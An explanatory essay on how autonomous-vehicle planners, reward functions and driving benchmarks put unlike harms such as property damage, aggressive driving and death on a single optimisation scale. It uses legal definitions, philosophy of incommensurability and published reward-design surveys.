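# Incommensurable harms in autonomous driving: what a single optimisation scale does to damage, road rage and manslaughter

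## What it means to put unlike harms on one scale

A self-driving car chooses its path through traffic by scoring many possible paths and taking the best one. To produce the scores, its designers usually have to express every harm that might occur along a path in a single unit, whether it is a scraped post, an intimidating manoeuvre or a dead pedestrian. In law and ordinary morality, these are different kinds of wrong. Things are incommensurable when they have no common unit of measurement, and the problem of incommensurable harms in autonomous driving is what happens to the differences between these wrongs when software adds the harms together.

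### Damage, road rage and manslaughter

Damage to an object is the easiest harm to define, because the object ends up worse than it was and a repair bill usually shows by how much. The object counts as damaged however the driver was behaving. Under the Oregon Department of Transportation's *Traffic Crash Analysis and Code Manual* (2018), a crash in Oregon is legally reportable if it kills or injures someone, or if it does more than $2,500 of damage to personal property. The dollar threshold applies only to the property.

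Road rage is a violent crime, though people often use the term for something milder. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) warns against this confusion and reserves "road rage" for an intentional assault by a driver or passenger, with a vehicle or a weapon, that happens on the road or results from an incident there. Aggressive driving is a looser category of traffic violations that encroach on other people's safe space, such as driving much faster than the surrounding traffic, running red lights or tailgating.

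NHTSA concedes that it has been hard to agree on a definition of aggressive driving, and its own wording has varied. Zero Deaths Maryland, a state road safety campaign, quotes a version that requires a combination of moving traffic offences. *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a page from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, gives a 2004 version that covers any driving that endangers, or is likely to endanger, people or property. The POP Center, which publishes guidance on policing, notes that inattentive drivers can do many of the same things without aggression, and that some state legislatures therefore require three or more such acts within a short period. Road rage, by contrast, always involves an intent to harm.

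Manslaughter here means involuntary manslaughter, an unlawful killing by someone who did not intend to kill. The Ninth Circuit's *16.4 Manslaughter—Involuntary (18 U.S.C. § 1112)*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires the jury to find that the defendant caused a death, acted with gross negligence, meaning wanton or reckless disregard for human life, and knew of the threat to others or had reason to foresee it. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Homicide* guidance, prosecutors in England and Wales charge manslaughter rather than murder when a person kills unlawfully without intending death or grievous bodily harm. The US federal statute, as published on govinfo, also defines a voluntary form, which covers killings in a sudden quarrel or the heat of passion, and English law has a counterpart for killers who lost control. The definition used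 here excludes these cases because the killers may well have meant to kill.

Damage, road rage and manslaughter are different kinds of harm, not small, medium and large amounts of one thing, so no number of scraped posts adds up to an assault or a killing. Damage is an outcome, whereas road rage and aggressive driving are ways of acting that can occur without any damage. A driver who sits two metres behind another car for ten miles and then turns off has driven aggressively but damaged nothing. Manslaughter combines an outcome with fault, which is the state of mind or lack of care that the law requires before a harm counts as a given offence. If a pedestrian steps out in front of a careful driver and dies, the death is not manslaughter.

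Official statistics reflect some of these differences. *Crash Events*, a training lesson from the US truck and bus safety agency (FMCSA), counts a crash as a motor vehicle traffic accident only if it did not result from a deliberate act. The same dent can therefore count if it came from a misjudged turn, but not if it came from deliberate ramming.

### How a planner turns harm into a number

The planner is the part of a driving system that picks the car's next path. In each short cycle, it generates paths the car could physically follow over the next few seconds, scores them and sets off along the best one. It then starts again with a new set. *VLM-E2E* (2025) describes a driving system that draws on models of driver attention and uses this type of planner.

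The score comes from a cost function, a formula that gives each candidate path one number. The planner searches for the path with the lowest number. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), the formula has four terms: path length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles, and a penalty for entering areas that traffic rules prohibit. A reward function is the same kind of formula with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Engineers use it to train a system by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning.

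The formula multiplies each ingredient by a weight, which sets how much it counts, before adding it to the total. In one part of the scoring formula in *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), comfort has a weight of 2, progress along the route 5, and the time before a predicted collision 7. Each of these scores runs from 0 to 1, so a drop of 0.2 in the time-to-collision score (0.2 × 7 = 1.4) lowers a path's total exactly as much as a drop of 0.7 in the comfort score (0.7 × 2 = 1.4). Any set of weights fixes exchange rates like this one, whether or not anyone writes them down.

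To take an invented example with rounder numbers, suppose a cost function gives a weight of 1 to a scraped bollard (one of the short posts that keep cars off a pavement), 5 to an act of aggressive tailgating, and 1,000 to a death. At these exchange rates, one act of tailgating counts as much as five scraped bollards, and one death counts as much as 200 acts of tailgating or 1,000 scraped bollards.

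Most harms on the road are risks rather than certainties, and a planner of this kind handles a risk by multiplying the harm's weight by its probability. Say the car can pass a delivery van in a narrow street in two ways. One is certain to scrape a bollard but endangers nobody, for a penalty of 1. The other misses the bollard but has a 1-in-2,000 chance of killing an oncoming cyclist, for a penalty of 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5. The planner chooses the smaller penalty and risks the cyclist's life. It would scrape the bollard only if the chance of a death were above 1 in 1,000. Most people would find that unacceptable and demand a larger weight on death. A weight of 1,000,000 would lower the switching point to one in a million, but no finite weight would remove it.

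The labels in the example also differ from the legal categories. There is an entry for death but none for manslaughter, so the full 1,000 applies whether the car was driving impeccably or recklessly when the person died. Tailgating stands in for road rage because a planner can work with the gap in metres to the car in front, whereas an assault depends on intent. But tailgating is an imperfect substitute. The Montana Department of Transportation's *Traffic Safety Practitioners Resource* defines unsafe driving as aggressive only if it is deliberate, shows ill intention or disregard for safety, and affects other people. A planner can use the gap to judge whether the driving is unsafe, but can tell little from it about whether the other conditions are met.

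It is also unclear what the 5 measures. OSHA explains that tailgating is dangerous because the driver behind may not have time to react if the car in front stops suddenly. But a planner that multiplies the chances of damage and death by their own weights has already counted that danger. If the extra 5 is not to count the same crashes twice, it must represent something about the conduct itself, perhaps the pressure on the driver in front or the breach of a rule that everyone else follows. The planner is then adding two outcomes and a way of acting in the same unit.

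### No common unit, or no ranking at all

Someone who objects to these exchange rates could be claiming that a death and a scraped bollard share no unit, or that the two cannot be ranked. People often infer the second claim from the first, which is a mistake because a death is plainly worse than a scraped bollard, whatever anyone thinks of the number 1,000.

People can rank two things without having a unit that measures the difference between them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a person may find oatmeal clearly better than cereal and yet be unable to say how much better. Similarly, most parents would put their child above a beach holiday, but few could make sense of asking how many holidays the child is worth. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) uses that pair in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* to show that, if the two shared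 a common unit, our attitudes to losing one and losing the other should differ only in degree.

Chang counts six ideas that philosophers have attached to the word "incommensurable", and recommends keeping it for the absence of a cardinal scale, meaning a scale with units. Some cardinal scales, such as Fahrenheit, support only statements about differences. Water boils 180 degrees above its freezing point, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Length also has a true zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. "One death equals 200 tailgatings" presupposes a scale like length, with a unit of harm, a zero at which there is no harm, and a true answer to how many times worse one thing is than another.

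Incomparability is a different failure. Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good, though Chang holds that some such pairs stand in a fourth relation, parity. The stock example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. A driving version might be a choice between a path that crowds a cyclist for several seconds and one that brakes hard enough to bruise a passenger. Whether such cases are incomparable or merely difficult is disputed, but they are at least candidates, unlike a choice between a death and a damaged bollard. It also makes no sense to call one path better without saying in what respect. The path that brakes hard is worse for the passenger's comfort but better for the cyclist's safety.

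According to the 2021 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), two things that lack a common unit may still be comparable, but incomparable things can never be placed on the same cardinal scale. The terms can confuse anyone who reads further, because Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, and the encyclopedia's current text now calls options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang's usage suits the case of cars better because it separates the question of units from the question of ranking.

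Failing to find a common unit for two things does not prove that there is none. The ancient Greek followers of Pythagoras coined the idea of incommensurability after finding that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal, though they could still see that the diagonal was longer. Later mathematicians put both lengths on the single scale of real numbers, so, as Chang remarks, the first supposed case of incommensurability was not a true one.

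A planner that adds harms together or multiplies them by probabilities depends on how much worse one harm is than another, which a ranking doesn't specify. Everyone may agree that a death is worse than tailgating and that tailgating is worse than a scraped bollard, but weights of 1, 2 and 3 fit that order as well as weights of 1, 5 and 1,000. If the choice were always between one certain death and one certain scrape, both sets would give the same answer. In the narrow street, the car would accept up to a one-in-three chance of killing the cyclist to spare the bollard if a death is weighted at 3, but only up to a one-in-1,000 chance if it is weighted at 1,000.

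### Why the problem arises in ordinary driving

Public discussion of the ethics of self-driving cars has concentrated on the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five workmen to one where it will kill one. In the version with cars, a crash is unavoidable and the software must choose the victim. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that this misrepresents the technology. The bystander makes one choice and knows exactly what will follow, whereas a car's software makes a long sequence of choices with incomplete information about its surroundings, and each choice only shifts the probabilities of what happens next.

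Roff discusses the philosopher Patrick Lin's defence of the thought experiment. Lin argues that it isolates questions that matter, such as whether numbers count and whether killing is worse than letting die, and that it reminds programmers that, unlike a driver in an emergency, they have time to get the answer right. Roff replies that a learning system needs someone to specify in advance what "right" is, so modelling the dilemma cannot supply the answer. She expected cars to run on a particular mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty, whereas the planners described above mostly score sampled paths. Her main point still holds, because these planners also choose repeatedly on the basis of predictions. Lin's point about programmers holds too, and it applies at least as strongly to the weights for an ordinary commute.

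An autonomous car distributes risk throughout a commute. A car between a lorry and a cyclist can move half a metre towards either, shifting some danger between the cyclist and its own passengers. Planners assign numerical penalties to such shifts even when no crash is in prospect. The planner in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a weighted penalty to the probability of collision on each path it samples, so it consistently favours safer paths. In *PlannerForge* (2026), which describes a tool for testing and tuning planners, driving modes such as "Comfort", "Sporty" and "Safety" are different sets of weights. "Sporty" puts more weight on keeping to the target speed and less on the predicted movements of obstacles. A choice of mode that looks like a matter of taste therefore changes how much weight the planner gives to speed relative to other people's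 safety.

Aggressive driving is just as ordinary. In September 2025 CollisionWeek reported a study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, in which 96 percent of drivers admitted to some aggressive behaviour in the past year. On most trips, a planner merging into that traffic will have to decide how closely to follow other vehicles, but it may never have to choose between victims.

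Each risk is small enough to overlook, but a fleet repeats it many times. Suppose passing a cyclist slightly too close adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a death each time. With a weight of 1,000 on death, that adds 0.0001 to the path's penalty, far less than scraping a bollard would, and a small gain in speed or smoothness could outweigh it. Over ten million such passes, one person dies on average, although no car in the fleet was ever in anything like a trolley dilemma.

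There are four views on putting unlike harms on one scale. The first is that a single scale is the right tool, because driving involves trading harms against each other anyway and explicit weights at least let people inspect those trade-offs. The second is that harms should be ranked, so that no saving in property could justify an increase in the risk to life. The third is that some conflicts have no correct weights. The fourth, which is closest to the criminal law, is that conduct and fault should be judged separately from any total of outcomes.

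## How driving software turns harms into a score

### From candidate paths to a choice

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a bus letting passengers off on a two-way street, and its planner generates only three candidate paths: wait behind the bus, squeeze past without crossing the centre line, or swing wide across the line. For each path, the planner predicts how many of the next eight seconds the car will lose, whether it will cross the line, and how likely it is to hit something. It then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. The weights here are 1 for each second lost, 3 for crossing the line and 10,000 for a collision.

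| Path | Delay | Crossing the line | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 × 1 = 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Squeeze past | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 1/2,000 × 10,000 = 5 | 6 |
| Swing wide | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 | 1/5,000 × 10,000 = 2 | 7 |

The car squeezes past because that path has the lowest total. The numbers are invented, and the collision risks are far too high for a real street, but any planner that adds up weighted terms chooses a path this way.

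Small changes to the weights change what the car does. If the designers double the collision weight to 20,000, the totals become 8, 11 and 9, and the car waits. If they instead cut the penalty for crossing the line from 3 to 1, the total for swinging wide falls to 5 and it becomes the best path. It also carries less than half the collision risk of squeezing past. The penalty for crossing a painted line therefore affects the danger to the bus passengers, though few people would think of it as a safety setting.

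A clipped wing mirror counts the same as a dead passenger in the collision column. To separate them, the designers would have to split collisions into kinds, then predict the probability of each kind and choose its weight. Anything without a column, such as the fright of a passenger who has to jump back, has a weight of zero.

### Training with a reward function

Reinforcement learning adds harms into a score during training, before the car reaches the road. The software drives, usually in a simulator, and receives a number from the reward function at every step. Training adjusts the software to raise its average total per trip. The finished system can drive without calculating the reward again, which makes the relative weights of different harms harder to find in it.

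Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms in these functions into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The weighted version of the formula is:

reward = (w₁ × safety) + (w₂ × progress) + (w₃ × comfort) + (w₄ × rules)

Most of the reviewed papers add the terms without weights. This gives every term a weight of 1, so there are still exchange rates between the terms, and they depend on how large a number each term happens to produce.

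*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the point values used in ten research projects. In one of them, a system called CIRL, the car loses 100 points for hitting a pedestrian or a vehicle and 50 for hitting anything else, such as a tree or pole. It also loses 100 points for every tenth of a second that it overlaps the pavement or the opposite lane, so one second in the wrong lane loses as many points as hitting ten pedestrians. Every tenth of a second, the car gains points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour, within limits. At 60 km/h, it regains the points lost for hitting a pedestrian in less than a fifth of a second.

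Another of the ten takes off 50 points for a collision and 50 for running out of time. In both projects a crash also ends the trip, so the car loses any points it would have earned on the rest of the route. That adds to the deterrent, but the loss is the same whether the car hit a person or a pole.

### Who sets the weights

Engineers usually set the weights by trial and error. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained the software, looked at how it drove, and adjusted the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. A team can finish this process without ever considering how many collisions with poles should count as much as one collision with a pedestrian. The weights may also suit only the situations the team tested.

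Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function and the settings around it, so outsiders would have had trouble checking the results. Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers for the details missing from the other nine.

Human judgement can shape the score more directly. The US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes a team that scored simulated driving on distance covered, lane-keeping, weaving and speeding, each with its own weight. The team compared these scores with ratings from human evaluators and refined the formula until the two consistently agreed. The first version of the formula had no term for injury or damage.

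Engineers can also estimate weights from recordings of human drivers through inverse reinforcement learning. They search for a reward function under which the recorded driving would have been the best choice. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues notes that this takes a lot of computation and varied data, while engineers who tune the weights by hand lack intuitive guidelines for balancing the terms.

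Gilbert, Dean and colleagues argue in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) that engineers who choose rewards are often making public policy decisions. They propose that developers publish a "Reward Report" that lists what a system optimises and why, and keep it up to date so that outside auditors and courts can examine it. For a car, such a report could show the ratio between the penalties for hitting a pedestrian and hitting a pole, though it would not settle what that ratio should be.

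### The parked-car test

A crash penalty is hard to judge on its own because its effect depends on how many points the car earns by driving. Knox and colleagues devised a test that converts the penalty into a crash rate. It compares three trips: the car arrives safely, crashes halfway, or stays parked. The indifference point is the crash rate at which driving scores the same on average as staying parked.

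Take a 10 km trip that earns 100 points, with a crash penalty of 1,000. A car that crashes halfway has earned 50 points and loses 1,000, for a total of −950. A parked car gets 0. If p is the probability of arriving safely, driving and parking score the same when:

100p − 950(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 950/1,050, or about 0.905, which is 9.5 safe trips for every crash. Those trips cover 95 km, and the half trip that ends in the crash adds 5 km. Driving and parking therefore have the same expected reward at one crash per 100 km, and driving has the higher expected reward for any car that crashes less often.

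In this example, the car earns 10 points per kilometre, so a crash penalty of 1,000 points cancels out the reward for 100 km of driving. A limit of one crash per million kilometres would require a penalty of 10 million points. The 1,000-point penalty is 10,000 times too small for that standard, though it looks severe beside a trip worth 100 points.

If every crash carried a penalty of 10 million, the car would have to avoid scraping bollards as reliably as it avoided killing people, and might hardly drive at all. A penalty that suits one of these harms will be badly wrong for the other. Setting a separate penalty for each type of crash would help, but someone would have to choose the ratio between them. Knox and colleagues suggest money as a common unit, which would at least give the numbers a meaning outside the formula.

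They applied the test in a survey that began as a 2021 preprint and appeared in a 2023 journal volume. The survey covered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information for the calculation. Seven of the nine reward functions scored crashing halfway higher than staying parked. Under those seven, parking is not the better choice at any crash rate, since even a certain crash scores higher.

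The other two functions ranked the trips correctly but tolerated frequent crashes. One, for crossing intersections, gave 1 point for success and subtracted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second that passed. On the survey's assumptions, a successful crossing scored 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1, and standing still until the time limit −1. Driving therefore scored the same on average as standing still if the car crashed once for about every five successful crossings, or once every 110 metres. For the other, stricter function, the equivalent rate was one crash per 1.02 km.

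For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision, including a rough figure for legally drunk 16- to 17-year-olds. A car could crash 2,000 times as often as those teenagers and still be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine reward functions.

The comparison is rough. Drivers do not report every bump to the police, so the human figures look better than they should. One of the nine functions came from a racing video game. The calculations also counted all points equally, whereas nearly all the papers gave less weight to points later in a trip. These problems are unlikely to account for a 2,000-fold gap.

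A safe arrival still earned more than a crash in all seven cases, so the flaw does not mean the research cars had learned to crash on purpose. It would matter when a safe arrival was unlikely and the right decision was not to drive. The survey covered published research, not the software in cars on public roads.

There was a practical reason for low penalties. Early in training the software drives badly, and if crashes are penalised too heavily, it may learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper level as the driving improves.

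### What newer designs changed

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues found many of the same weaknesses. The simplest and most common kind of safety term gives every collision the same penalty, so a slow bump counts as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some newer functions vary the penalty by what the car hits, and others by its speed. None of the reviewed papers enforced speed limits strictly. They penalised speeding by degree, so a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh the penalty.

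*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose path is blocked by a stationary object. A person would wait, but if the reward function takes off points for every second without progress, the lost points eventually exceed the penalty for a collision, and driving into the object scores better than waiting. The paper's own design has no penalty for running out of time, but it takes off a fraction of a point at every step for falling short of a desired speed, so the total penalty still grows during a long wait.

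They also rank the goals of driving by priority, with progress and the avoidance of risky situations first, driving style second and comfort third. But the software still adds the three levels together, with weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so the ranking only sets exchange rates between them. Four points of driving style offset one point of progress.

The crash penalty in this design depends on speed but not on what the car hits. It rises from 25 points at very low speed to 50 at the top speed of 6 metres per second. A car that leaves the permitted road area loses 50 points at any speed. Hitting something at half the top speed therefore loses the car 37.5 points, fewer than it would lose by leaving the road to avoid the collision. This ranking may be sensible if the obstacle is a crate and the alternative is a ditch, but it is hard to defend if the obstacle is a child. The simulated traffic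 in the study consisted of vehicles and static obstacles, so the car never faced the choice between hitting a child and leaving the road.

The design reduced crashes in simulation. At intersections without traffic lights and in fairly light traffic, a car trained only on traffic rules and progress collided in 42.5 percent of trials. Adding terms for driving style and comfort lowered this to 35.5 percent, and then adding the term for risky situations lowered it to 19.6 percent. In the densest traffic, adding the risk term cut collisions from 62.7 to 38.8 percent, but it also raised the share of trials that ended off the road from zero to 12.8 percent. These research systems crash far too often to be acceptable on a street, but the results show that adding a term for the danger before a crash can change behaviour a great deal.

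### Exchange rates in public benchmarks

Benchmark penalties are public, so readers can more easily see how much each harm counts relative to the others. *CARLA* (2017) introduced an open simulator for urban driving, and the simulator's public leaderboard ranks driving software by a single score. That score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and falls with each infraction.

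CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* multiplies the score by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.70 for running a red light. Running two red lights therefore leaves 0.49 of the score, slightly less than hitting one pedestrian does, and two collisions with static objects leave 0.42. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* kept these figures and added penalties for driving too slowly and for failing to yield to emergency vehicles.

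The current rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, assign a coefficient to each type of infraction. The penalty factor is 1 ÷ (1 + the sum of the coefficients for all infractions).

| Infraction | Score kept after one, versions 1.0 and 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Score kept after one, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
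| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The penalty for a single infraction has hardly changed, but infractions now combine differently. Running two red lights leaves 1 ÷ 1.8 = 0.56 of the score, so it no longer lowers the score more than hitting a pedestrian, which leaves 0.50. Running three red lights still does, as does hitting two static objects; either leaves 0.45. In the current version, hitting one pedestrian carries the same weight as running two and a half red lights or four stop signs.

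Both formulas also deduct fewer points for each further pedestrian hit. The first halves the score under either set of rules. On a completed route with no other infractions, the second removes another 25 points out of 100 under the old rules and about 17 under the new ones. Few people would say that the second person a car hits matters less than the first. The smaller deduction is a side effect of keeping the score between 0 and 100.

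NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, is much harsher. A single at-fault collision with a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vehicle reduces the score to zero, regardless of comfort or progress. An at-fault collision with one static object, such as a traffic cone, halves the score, but a second also reduces it to zero. "At fault" here depends mostly on the geometry of the crash, such as whether the car hit something with its front, and does not mean legal fault.

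Leaderboards use these penalties to rank research software, and nobody has to copy them into a car. But a team that wants to score well has a reason to accept, during development, the trade-offs between harms that the penalties imply, including any that the organisers never meant to endorse.

### How aggression enters the score

A planner can measure gaps but not intent, so designers who want to discourage aggressive driving use proxies for it. Two common ones are headway, the time the car would take to cover the gap to the vehicle ahead, and time to collision, the time until the two would touch if both kept their current speeds. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues favour time to collision because a small value nearly always means that someone has to react at once, whereas a short headway may not be critical.

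Time to collision is a reasonable way to measure danger, but it can miss tailgating altogether. Suppose one car follows 10 metres behind another at 72 km/h (20 metres per second). Its headway is half a second, which most drivers in front would find threatening. But as long as both cars hold the same speed, the gap never closes, so the time to collision is infinite and a penalty based on it would be zero.

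The 2025 design by Abouelazm and colleagues handles this better. For cars travelling in the same direction, it calculates the gap needed to avoid a collision if the leader braked as hard as possible while the car behind kept accelerating for 0.3 seconds and then braked gently. With their settings, two cars moving at 6 metres per second should be about 7.4 metres apart, even though neither is gaining on the other. The penalty rises as the gap shrinks below that distance. The formula doesn't include the driver's state of mind, so the penalty would be the same for an impatient driver and an inattentive one.

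Other reward functions encourage assertive driving. One in the Knox survey gives half a point for overtaking and takes off 10 for a collision, so overtaking twenty times offsets a crash, ignoring a small penalty for changing lanes. The designers presumably wanted the car to get past slow traffic, but the function gives the same half point for a courteous pass and an intimidating one if neither ends in a collision.

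Knox and colleagues would object to many of these terms. They follow the standard textbook advice that designers should reward the outcomes they want rather than the behaviour they think will produce them. By their count, 13 of the 19 papers included terms that break this rule, such as those for staying in the centre of the lane or keeping away from other vehicles. Such terms can backfire, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

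On this advice, a tailgating penalty belongs in the function only if it represents something other than the crashes that tailgating causes, such as the intimidation of another driver. Knox and colleagues leave some room for such a penalty, because their list of proper goals includes obeying the law and the effects on people in other cars. They found legal compliance hard to turn into a number, because the law punishes offences with fines, lost time and sometimes prison, and there is no obvious way to convert between them.

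Aggression can also enter through the data. Since nearly all the drivers in the AAA Foundation's survey admitted to some aggressive behaviour, recordings of ordinary traffic will contain plenty of it. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, examines inverse reinforcement learning on a mixture of calm and aggressive drivers. The method fits one reward function to all of them, and the result tends to be an arbitrary average or to favour one style. When mostly safe data includes a minority of hostile drivers, the software copies some of their hostile behaviour and collides more often than if it had learned from a safe driver alone.

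Koev's remedy is to split the reward into the car's own progress and its effect on neighbouring vehicles, and to let the designer choose the balance. In his tests on two grid worlds and a simulated intersection, this could steer the software towards a chosen style. This makes the choice visible, but the balance is still an exchange rate between the car's progress and other people's.

Many reward functions have no term for aggression. The 2024 review found a minimum headway rule in only one paper. Without a headway term, following closely lowers the score only if it raises the predicted chance of a crash.

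### The over-cautious car

A car can also cause trouble by being too careful. If its designers penalise crashes heavily and give little credit for progress, it may wait at a junction through gaps that most drivers would take. The CARLA leaderboard now penalises software that fails to roughly keep up with nearby traffic, with a coefficient of up to 0.4, the same as for running a red light. The penalty can apply after each quarter of the route. A car that received the maximum all four times would keep 1 ÷ 2.6 = 0.38 of its score, less than a car that kept pace with traffic and hit a pedestrian.

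Suppose the driver waiting behind the hesitant car loses his temper, swerves round it and deliberately forces it off the road. He has committed road rage by NHTSA's definition. The hesitant car broke no rule and damaged nothing, yet a bolder car might have avoided the incident. If the planner's cost function has no term for other drivers' reactions, the wait will add almost nothing to the score. A penalty for slowness is a crude substitute, because it is the same whether the people behind are furious or content.

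A more sophisticated planner could predict the anger. Suppose it estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance that waiting will provoke an attack, and gives an attack a weight of 5,000, for a penalty of 5. Pulling out into a small gap carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting a cyclist, which has a weight of 40,000, for a penalty of 4. The planner pulls out because that penalty is lower. To avoid a crime someone else might commit, it has shifted danger onto a cyclist who did nothing wrong.

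There is a case for counting the other driver's anger, since an attack would hurt a passenger whoever was to blame, and ignoring a foreseeable danger would be careless. But the planner treats a violent driver the same way as a patch of ice. A court would hold the driver responsible for the attack, while the planner counts it against the car's decision to wait. If many cars worked like this, other people would have to accept the most risk to accommodate the drivers most likely to turn violent.

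## The case for a single scale

Defenders of a single scale argue that anyone who chooses consistently between risks already acts as if each harm had a weight, so it is better to write the weights down than to leave them hidden. They can argue this without believing that a death and a scraped bollard are the same kind of harm. The argument rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which derives a number for each risky option from preferences between the options.

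### From preferences to weights

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply the theorem to whole histories of what a machine observes and does. For a car, A, B and C can stand for complete trips. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that they are equally good. The expression pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

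| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both | Any two options can be ranked, if only as equally good |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Rankings do not go round in circles |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p between 0 and 1 | Mixing both options with the same chance of the same third thing does not change which is better |
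| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the option in the middle |

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u that gives every option a number, with two properties:

- A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B)
- u(pA + (1 − p)C) = p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(C)

Under the second property, a gamble is worth the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A planner relies on the same rule when it multiplies a harm's weight by its probability.

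The weights of 1 and 1,000 in the narrow-street example can now be derived. Let N be a trip without any harm, B a trip with a scraped bollard and D a trip with a death. N is better than B, and B is better than D, so by continuity there must be a gamble between N and D that is exactly as good as B. Say someone judges that a certain scrape is as bad as a 1-in-1,000 chance of a death:

B ~ 0.999N + 0.001D

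u(B) = 0.999 × u(N) + 0.001 × u(D)

The theorem lets us choose the zero and the unit, as with a temperature scale, so we can set u(N) = 0 and u(B) = −1. Then −1 = 0.001 × u(D), so u(D) = −1,000. If we reverse the signs so that larger numbers mean greater harm, the scrape has a weight of 1 and the death a weight of 1,000.

We can add tailgating to the scale in the same way. If a death has a weight of 1,000 and one act of tailgating is as bad as a 1-in-200 chance of a death, tailgating has a weight of 5. We measure both harms from the same starting point, a harmless trip, and the ratio between two differences stays the same whichever zero and unit we pick. We therefore don't need to find a natural zero of harm or explain what tailgating and death have in common.

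The axioms are weaker than they look. Independence lets a planner ignore a danger that is the same on every path, such as a deer that might jump out whichever way the car goes. Continuity implies that a small enough risk of a death is worth taking to save a bollard. People already take such a risk, callous as it sounds, when they send a van to replace one, because every drive carries a small chance of killing someone.

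### The price implied by a speed

A car that drives through a village at 50 km/h rather than 30 saves its passengers time but is more likely to kill someone. Its designers may never have compared the two, but dividing the hours saved by the extra deaths gives the rate at which their car trades one for the other. Choosing 30 sets a different rate. Only a stationary car avoids the trade, so designers who refuse to state a rate still build one into the software, where nobody can question it.

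Governments make the same trade when they set speed limits, and a change in US law allowed two economists to estimate the rate. A national limit of 55 mph had applied since 1974, originally to save fuel. In 1987 Congress let states raise it to 65 mph on rural interstates (motorways outside cities), and forty states did so immediately. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) compared the hours that drivers saved with the additional deaths.

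The economists could not simply compare fast roads with slow ones, because drivers slow down in bad weather and on dangerous roads. This is why ordinary regressions in the companion paper, Ashenfelter and Greenstone's *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), show almost no relation between speed and deaths. The economists therefore used the new limit as an instrumental variable, something that changes speeds but should affect deaths only through speed. They had full data for 21 states that raised the limit and seven that kept it at 55. They also had data for urban interstates and other main rural roads, where states were not allowed to raise the limit. If deaths rose on rural interstates but not on these other roads, the weather or better cars were unlikely to explain the rise.

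In the published version, Ashenfelter and Greenstone put the increase in average speed at about 2.5 mph, or 4 percent, although the limit had risen by 10 mph. The fatality rate rose by roughly 35 percent. Ashenfelter told a student newspaper, The Daily Princetonian, that 45 million hours were saved and 360 lives lost, or about 125,000 hours per life (*Professors calculate monetary statistical value of human life*, 2002). At the average wage, those 125,000 hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of around a third.

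This is an upper limit on the value that the states placed on a life. A state that accepted the trade must have thought the hours worth at least as much as the life, but it might have accepted fewer hours. Inferring any value from the decision also requires assuming that lawmakers knew about the trade-off and chose roughly what a typical driver and voter would have chosen. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find both assumptions plausible. A widely circulated report from 1984 had described the effects of higher limits on speeds and deaths, and no state that raised its limit later lowered it again.

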